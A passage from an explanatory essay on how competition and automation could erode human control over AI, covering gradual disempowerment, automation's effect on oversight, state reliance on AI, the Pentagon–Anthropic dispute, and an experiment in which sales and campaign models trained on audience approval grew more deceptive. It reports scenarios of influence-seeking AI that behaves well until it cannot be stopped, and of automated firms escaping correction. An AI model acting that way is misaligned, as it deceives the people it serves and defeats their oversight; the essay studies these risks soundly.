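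AI has some of the features that helped control CFCs and make airlines safer. A few companies supply the leading models, so governments could regulate them instead of every business that rents a model, much as they could regulate the makers of CFCs instead of every refrigerator owner. AI also fails often and on a small scale, which gives investigators many cases to learn from if companies report what went wrong. An arrangement like the airlines' could work well for AI software used by insurers or hospitals.

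AI lacks other features that made CFCs easier to control. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, but an instruction inside a company's software or the removal of a human check leaves no such trace. CFCs were also a small part of the economy and had replacements. Firms and armies want AI for a very wide range of work, and often the only substitute for a dangerous use is paying people to do the job more slowly. The airline method of learning from accidents has a more basic limit, because it works only if society survives them. It therefore offers little protection against a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller ones.

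Customers won't reliably supply the missing pressure. Rönn cites a 2016 study in *Science* in which most people agreed that driverless cars should protect everyone on the road equally, including pedestrians, even if passengers were harmed as a result. But they were three times less likely to buy such a car for themselves. This is Steve's position again, and it suggests that people might vote for a rule they would not follow voluntarily.

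Rönn expects some countries to drop safety rules, including requirements for human supervision, to attract AI companies, much as tax havens attract money. He proposes using global supply chains and reputation to make companies that behave badly lose access to partners they depend on. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put similar pressure on countries. AI's supply chains could serve this purpose because very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips. But the governments that would have to enforce such a rule are themselves competing for AI, more than they ever competed over the spray cans affected by the Protocol.

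## What happens to human control when AI replaces staff

Safety rules work only if somebody notices a breach and is free to act on it. Pilots report their own mistakes, inspectors check filters, and an insurance assessor can refuse to send an unfair letter. If AI takes over these jobs, the firm may run as well as before, but no person is left in them to object. If AI takes over nearly all jobs, people could also lose the more basic protection of being needed by firms and governments.

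### Influence from acting and influence from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor any AI that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also published the argument at a machine-learning conference, in a position paper called *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

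1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
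5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys influence over the law.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and this could be permanent.

In the paper, "alignment" means how far a system satisfies people's wishes. *Explicit alignment* comes from what people do on purpose, and *implicit alignment* from the system's need for them. People put deliberate pressure on Birch, the invented insurer that lets AI decide its claims, when customers move to a rival, clerks go on strike or voters push for tougher regulation. But Birch also needs trained staff who are well enough to work, and customers whose wages cover their premiums. It therefore has some interest in people's schooling, health and pay, even if its directors never think about them.

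Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every economy has had it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people buy things with money they earn by working. If the work disappeared and nothing replaced the wages, firms would have much less reason to make what people want.

The paper gives four reasons why firms would hand over work to AI even if few people wanted the overall result. A firm that insists on close human oversight may decide more slowly than a competitor that does not. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but almost nothing comparable for AI. Finally, people and firms stop investing in skills that they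 expect machines to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive. This can begin before the AI does the work well. For example, a school-leaver who decides against training as a claims assessor because she expects the jobs to disappear makes it harder for insurers to do without the software.

*Relative disempowerment* means that people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence. Suppose people direct £90 of the £100 spent in an economy. If the economy grows to £1,000 and people direct £200 of it, they are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%, and AI systems decide how to spend the rest. This could easily go unchallenged, since most people would feel richer. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. It requires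 an economy that needs almost no human work, so it would not happen before AGI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that relying on other institutions to step in can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

### Two earlier stories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to measure whether an advertisement persuaded a voter than whether it helped him work out what he believes, and easier to count reported crimes than to know how many happened. As organisations rely more on AI, they get better at hitting the measure but may drift away from its purpose. A police force that aims for fewer complaints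 could suppress them. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to work out how to repair it.

This part of Christiano's story can begin with quite limited AI. Another part requires systems with a detailed understanding of the world, some of which seek influence for its own sake. The influence-seeking systems behave well while doing so brings them more responsibility, then stop when society can no longer recover from their failure, perhaps during a war or natural disaster. Christiano adds that if people fix every small failure promptly, there may be no medium-sized failures to warn them, which would make it harder to learn from AI accidents as airlines learn from theirs.

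He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would be hard to reverse course. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI system as a whole is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Even much less powerful AI could leave an organisation with few other ways to get its work done. If Birch wanted to return to human assessors after ten years, most would have retired or changed trades.

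In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies. Software first helps managers and then replaces them, and companies that refuse it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. Some countries loosen their rules to attract them, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. By the time everyone realises the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

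Critch tells the story in several versions. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but competition leads to the same outcome. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Making one company or one AI system safe would therefore not be enough, because another could take its place. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as working on the individual systems.

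### When machines do nine tasks out of ten

The companies Critch describes eventually run without people, which presupposes AGI. For AI to cause a catastrophe before AGI, human control would have to fail while firms still need human staff. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would fail then. He wants governments to prevent AGI, which he defines as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks this combination is what would let machines replace people wholesale. He expects AI tools without it to be disruptive, but thinks societies can govern their risks as they do those of other powerful technologies.

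Suppose a product takes ten tasks to make, all of them essential. If machines do nine, the people who do the tenth can still stop production by walking out. They may even be better off than before. Suppose 100 workers can each do one task for one unit of the product a day. Without machines, ten people work on each task and together they make 10 units a day. If machines do five of the tasks, 20 people can work on each of the others, and output rises to 20 units. With eight tasks automated, it rises to 50. Labour still limits output, so employers compete for workers and wages rise.

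But suppose there are only enough machines to make 60 units a day. Once the machines do nine of the ten tasks, only 60 people are needed for the tenth, and the other 40 compete with them for jobs. Wages fall, although production would still stop without human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a chart from a simplified model in which wages also grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers can therefore lose most of their individual bargaining power and still be able to stop production together, but only if the unemployed refuse to replace them.

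A veto is also of little use to people who do not know that anything is wrong. At Birch, the tenth task might be visiting burnt houses to photograph the damage. The visitors could halt the whole business, but they never see which claims the system refuses, and the assessors who would have seen this have gone. Birch has therefore lost human judgement about its claims long before it can do without human labour.

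Keeping a few assessors as reviewers helps less than one might hope. Suppose each reviews 16 decisions a day and the system makes a serious mistake in one of every 200. A reviewer then sees a mistake about every twelve working days. If the system improves to one mistake in 5,000, that becomes about every 312 working days, or more than a year. Customers suffer fewer mistakes, but the reviewer gets almost no practice at spotting them, and a manager who wants to save money sees an employee who rarely finds anything. This makes Hendrycks's story of fading checks quite plausible. If the fault is in Birch's own rules, a reviewer who only compares decisions with those rules will not find it.

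Automation can also improve oversight. A regulator with good software could search a million refusals for patterns that no human assessor would have noticed, if the law gives it access to the records and its staff want to examine them.

Before AGI, the danger depends more on which jobs AI takes than on how many. If automation stops halfway, it matters a great deal whether the remaining people approve decisions or pack boxes, though Critch is right that the order makes little difference if AI eventually takes every job. Focusing on which jobs AI takes makes the selection-pressure argument more defensible, because the argument no longer depends on mass unemployment. It also makes the problem easier to solve, since a law can require that a limited number of important posts be held by qualified people with the time and authority to overrule the system.

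### Whether anyone would stay in charge

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?*, called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asked when humans were ever in control to begin with. Anyone would be almost powerless if the rest of society united against him, with or without AI, but this hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals, because people do not collude that well. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude better, especially across the border between China and America. He also notes that people were cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very little money, and expects AI to have many human owners who keep one another in check.

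His point about collusion is a good objection to the idea that AI systems will join forces against humanity, but it is less damaging to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which blames ordinary incentives and competition. The thousand fish farms in Alexander's example ruin their lake without colluding, and having more independent owners would make an agreement to protect it harder to reach. The point about ownership is more serious, since people who own AI would still have an income and some influence after losing their jobs.

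The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this objection. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and their AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The post accepts that most people could lose power as wealth becomes concentrated. But it doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not serve their interests. Aligned AI could give them truthful warnings, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The post's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

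Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that formal authority need not bring real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say over how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks the heads of large institutions are often closer to servants than masters, and he expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person at the top. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The objection is fair, and it suggests that leaders would notice and resist, although the kings' resistance failed.

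A similar exchange concerned property. Owning shares protects people only as long as a government enforces their rights. The post's author answered that everyone's property already depends on the government, and asked why this would matter more in the future. A defender of the paper replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Both points are correct, but someone with no wages has more to lose if the government fails.

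Both sides agree that harmful ideologies could do more damage if AI could spread them without people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken the community that spread it, which limited the damage. According to the post, consumers would still reject content that harms them, because they would have the money. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what consumers want.

The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from better AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one of the paper's authors lists this argument among the ways researchers avoid the subject. That is unfair to the argument, which may well be right for some harms, though not for oversight that lapses unnoticed. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggested building AI that accepts correction and, like a prosthetic leg, extends a person's own abilities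 instead of carrying the person around. Kulveit and his co-authors do not think this would solve the problem, possibly because they doubt everyone would get such an AI.

Readers on both sides wanted more detail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for specific activities that harm people and an estimate of how strong the incentives behind them would be. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The criticism is justified, because *Gradual Disempowerment* measures few of the many pressures it identifies.

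Much of this dispute does not affect the argument for a catastrophe before AGI. That argument requires only that most people lose the ability to object, even if a small group of owners keeps its power. Those owners would want to survive, but that may not make them cautious, since the ten firms would also want to survive and still did best by risking a shared collapse. A smaller group would, however, have better reasons to hold back.

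### Slow adoption and continued supervision

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that AI will replace staff quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they accept that AI may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades. In May 2026 they listed some of the delays in their newsletter of the same name. Companies have to turn a new ability into a usable product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, noting that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these delays do not restrain someone who wants to use AI for an attack, and they rely on better defences against such misuse.

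They also expect people to stay in control. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In the example, people would keep the tenth task, and it would be the one that keeps them in control. But supervision costs money, and Birch will pay for it only if mistakes are expensive for Birch itself, or if customers or the law require it.

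Critics question whether "normal" is the right word for this future. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. If so, he and Kulveit disagree more about whether the remaining human role carries any real authority than about how much AI will do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually without resembling those of earlier technologies. That is true, but gradual change would still give legislators more time.

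### How far replacement has gone

The newest figures show fast adoption of AI and, so far, limited replacement of staff. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, though technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. A firm can count as a user without having replaced any staff.

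Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises on AI, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step work, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Competition can hardly force a company to copy its rivals' AI if that AI doesn't affect their profits, although managers may copy it anyway because they expect it will soon.

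In an update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not prove that AI caused the gap. If the gap lasts, it could matter more for oversight than its size suggests, because people learn to recognise bad work by doing junior jobs. An insurer that stops hiring trainees today will have fewer experienced assessors in ten years, even if it never dismisses anyone.

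AI companies report the fastest change. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

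All the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are self-reported, and both companies benefit from appearing to make rapid progress. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues showed how much such claims depend on definitions when they examined Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not clearly define what counted as human intervention. "Leads" could be defined just as loosely. Taken at face value, though, the OpenAI figures look like the example of the ten tasks, with machines doing a large share of the work and people still able to stop it.

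*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The surveys of firms and workers measure neither. They would count Birch as a company that uses AI but would not record that nobody there can overrule a refusal any more.

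## How war, taxes and surveillance tie states to AI

It is harder to show that competition selects among states than among firms, because a badly run government can last for decades, while a badly run insurer eventually loses its customers or its money. But governments have strong reasons to rely on AI, because it can help them fight wars, raise money and keep order.

### Competition among states that rarely die

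The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that war made the state and the state made war. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites his phrase among the classic accounts of state power. A European king needed an army to survive, money to pay it, and officials, registers and courts to collect the money. Kings who built all this absorbed the territory of those who did not. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If states still survived or disappeared this way, a government that kept AI out of its army would be risking its existence.

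The political scientist Scott Abramson doubts that even early modern Europe worked this way. For *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), he gathered yearly data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small states continued to survive and prosper, especially where trade had made towns rich. Much of the fall in Tilly's count of states came later, first when Napoleon's wars eliminated most of the small German states and then when Germany and Italy unified.

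Conquest has since become rarer still. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About a quarter of the states that existed between 1816 and 2000 died violently, nearly all of them before the end of the Second World War. She attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States has helped to uphold. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Fazal also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. A government cannot copy another country's location, so these deaths do little to spread any practice.

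Selection by conquest would be weak today, by a rough calculation. Suppose that one state in a thousand loses its independence each year, and that military AI halves this risk. States with the AI would then gain on the others by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If other states didn't copy them, they would need almost 9,000 years to go from 10% of all states to 90%, compared with about 370 years for the American factories that cut safety in the earlier calculation.

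But states do imitate one another, and they can survive heavy losses. Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine, and each army has copied the other's drones and jamming equipment, often within months. Generals also have to prepare for what a rival might have in five years, so fear can lead states to adopt a weapon that has never helped win a war, even one that makes escalation more likely. Most of the pressure on states therefore works through imitation, as it seems to among firms. Governments can agree to resist that pressure, as they did when they phased out CFCs, if each can check what the others are doing.

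Leaders also lose office far more often than states lose their independence. A president who faces an election in two years, or a dictator who fears an uprising, has reason to prefer AI that helps now, even if it leaves the country worse off in twenty years. This creates the short-term pressure that the selection argument depends on, even if no state is conquered.

### When rulers need fewer taxpayers

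War also gave ordinary people some influence over their rulers. In Tilly's account, kings who wanted taxes and recruits had to bargain for them, and often granted parliaments and legal rights in return. A government that gets its money elsewhere has less need to bargain. Bargaining over taxes and recruits is the most basic form of implicit alignment, the influence people have because they are needed.

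In his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that democracy was very rare among large states until about two centuries ago. He suspects that industrialisation helped it spread, partly by giving ordinary people more bargaining power. If automation takes that power away, democracy could turn out to be a passing phase. This is speculative, because historians still disagree about why democracy spread.

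In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AGI produces the wealth, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. The title alludes to the *resource curse*, the idea that oil-rich governments neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. For now, governments still depend heavily on their citizens' taxes. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, although part of the income tax falls on investments.

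However, workers could lose their bargaining power well before they stop being needed. Suppose a ruler collects £80 billion a year in taxes on work, and workers will withhold a fifth of it unless he allows free elections. He expects elections to cost him £5 billion a year he could otherwise hand to his friends. Refusing would cost £16 billion, so he gives in. Automation then cuts revenue from taxes on work to £20 billion, while taxes on AI companies make up the difference. Refusing now costs only £4 billion, so he does better to cancel the elections. This becomes true once revenue from taxes on work falls below £25 billion, almost a third of the original amount.

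The example assumes that workers can hurt the ruler only by withholding their own taxes. If they still do an essential task in the AI companies, a strike would also stop the profits he now depends on. He would then have to keep bargaining with those workers, though not necessarily with anyone else.

Oil states are the closest historical test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens citizens' demand for a say in how the money is spent. They can also afford more police and soldiers.

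Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may rely on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing, in which case oil did not make it undemocratic. They therefore compared each country with its own past over long periods, in some cases going back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not tend to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

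Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit in many countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and received far more of the money. From about 1980, oil-rich autocracies became less likely to turn into democracies. This reconciles much of the evidence, but it makes the resource curse look less like a general law.

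If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company resembles the oil states before nationalisation, which received only part of the money from their own wells. A government that owns or heavily taxes a leading AI company is closer to the oil states after nationalisation. The oil evidence also gives more reason to fear that AI will keep existing autocrats in power than that it will topple established democracies. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one.

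The comparison with oil is imperfect, because AI could make rulers more dependent on people in some ways and less in others. AI engineers, unlike oil wells, can move abroad, and an AI company needs customers with money to spend. But oil-rich rulers still needed large numbers of loyal police, and AI can take over part of their work.

### What facial recognition did for Chinese police and their suppliers

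The best direct evidence that AI helps a government keep control, and that the government helps the AI industry in return, comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the use of facial recognition there. A draft by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021), subtitled *the Symbiosis of Autocrats and Innovators*, set two conditions for such a relationship. The technology must make an autocrat more likely to keep power, and his spending on it for that purpose must lead to further innovation.

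The published study combined several sets of records. A database of news reports supplied 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The finance ministry's records covered nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. In one of these contracts, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. A government register listed the new software of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

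Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. The average prefecture, a city or district with its own local government, had two or three incidents a quarter, but some had far more. An increase of one standard deviation, about 18 incidents, was associated with roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter.

The police might have been buying the technology anyway because they expected trouble, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test this. Thunder, for example, can affect whether a crowd gathers on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but has no obvious connection with police purchasing. Unrest attributed to such conditions had an even larger effect on purchases. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Those that had bought more AI later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.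 This slightly supports the revenue argument, because a ruler who needs fewer police has fewer people to keep loyal.

Facial recognition also seems to have reduced unrest. Some weather makes unrest more likely, but it had less effect where security agencies already owned a lot of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half when agencies had also bought more cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce the effect either, which makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more technology and less unrest.

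The result for facial recognition alone is not especially strong. Beraja and colleagues calculated it in four ways, and in two of them it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a result that large between 5% and 10% of the time if the technology had no effect. People who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be just as angry as before, so a quieter city does not necessarily have a more secure government.

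The suppliers gained too. Within two years of winning its first contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Both commercial and government products increased, perhaps because a company can reuse what it learns from police data. Companies with such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, although the study found only 176 export deals in total. Companies without contracts did not suffer noticeably.

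These figures count products without measuring their quality or originality. The program that sorted products by customer had a median accuracy of 72%, so the split between commercial and government software is uncertain. Beraja and colleagues also had to infer a political motive from the timing of a contract. They say that China's stability does not depend mainly on AI and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression. Only 14% of the companies ever won a public security contract. The study therefore provides good evidence of a mutualism, in which both sides benefit at the expense of people who would like to protest, but not that either side would fail without the other.

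Generalising from one technology in one country is risky, particularly when a single party there controls the police and can punish companies that refuse to help. But government orders can also stimulate innovation in democracies. Beraja and colleagues give the example of DARPA, the American military's research agency, whose work led to the internet. That example doesn't show whether elected governments use such technology to entrench themselves.

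### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen the other in one respect and restrain it in another, so they object to the common picture of the two as simple rivals. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic both strengthened and restrained each other in 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly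 how the department used Claude, so it had to trust the department to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the US defence department demanded permission to use Claude for everything the law allowed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in the second. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

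Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth gave the military itself up to six months to switch suppliers. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. A day later, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

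Judge Rita Lin pointed out that a company can hardly be both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. The contradiction suggests how much the Pentagon wanted Claude, but the Pentagon depended on AI more than on Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". This is a very direct selection pressure, because a supplier that insists on its own limits loses the business to one that does not. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place as a supplier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and not a neutral observer, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

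Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. It still refused, which shows that a company can resist such pressure at least for a time. A smaller company with one big government customer might not have been able to refuse.

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off Claude once the department has installed it, although the department had cited that possibility as a danger.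 The government later emphasised a different risk, that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivering it.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Those judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A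 Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

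The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might use the same power to block something most voters want. But "lawful" is a poor safeguard where legislators have not yet considered what AI makes possible. The executive gets most of the discretion there, and voters may not know how it uses that discretion.

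Neither court protected the two limits themselves. Even Judge Lin said the department is free to choose another vendor. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for speaking out, but not from losing its customer to a more compliant rival.

### How far elections, courts and rival agencies can restrain such ties

The parts of a democratic government can act against one another, so dependence on AI need not put the government beyond control. Judge Lin stopped an order from the president and the defence secretary within a month. In April, while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude Anthropic, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use the company's new model, Mythos. Agencies wanted different things from Anthropic, which made it harder for any one of them to shut the company out.

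Agencies are a much weaker check when the president takes sides. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful, and so were the orders of eight other departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. Within hours of the president's post, most of the eight had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. Courts may also be reluctant to intervene on national security. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They also suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the decision. If other courts agree, judges could defer most to the government on the AI systems that are least understood.

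Judges have been bolder about policing and welfare. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal records to look for possible welfare fraud, because it violated people's right to private life. That August the English Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling did not ban the technology, and the police resumed using it after rewriting their rules.

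Elections can force larger changes, though often late. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on software that scored applicants by risk. Many had fallen deep into debt by the time the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later. Voters can also choose more surveillance, particularly when they are worried about crime. San Francisco's elected officials banned the police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, but in March 2024 voters loosened the city's rules on police surveillance technology.

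All of these checks require someone to find out what the government is doing and object. The Dutch parents had lawyers, journalists and members of parliament on their side, and a Cardiff resident brought the case against the South Wales police. But military and intelligence uses of AI are usually secret, and the people they affect may never learn of them. The Pentagon's dispute reached the courts only because Anthropic refused the new terms and could afford to sue.

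## How AI systems behave when they compete for customers, votes and profit

Commercial AI is easier to study than secret military systems. Researchers can simulate a small market or election, reward AI systems for winning customers or votes, and compare their behaviour before and after the rewards. They can also study petrol prices, rents and news feeds, which software has helped to determine for years.

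### Training on an audience's approval

The most direct experiment is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), named after Alexander's essay. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different life stories, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The campaign and social media tasks worked the same way, with simulated voters and social media users in place of customers.

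The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o checked their messages for false or harmful content. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The table gives the results of the second version of the training. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained version 55% of the time.

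| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models and both kinds of training, bad behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama became more engaging on social media while spreading less disinformation, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

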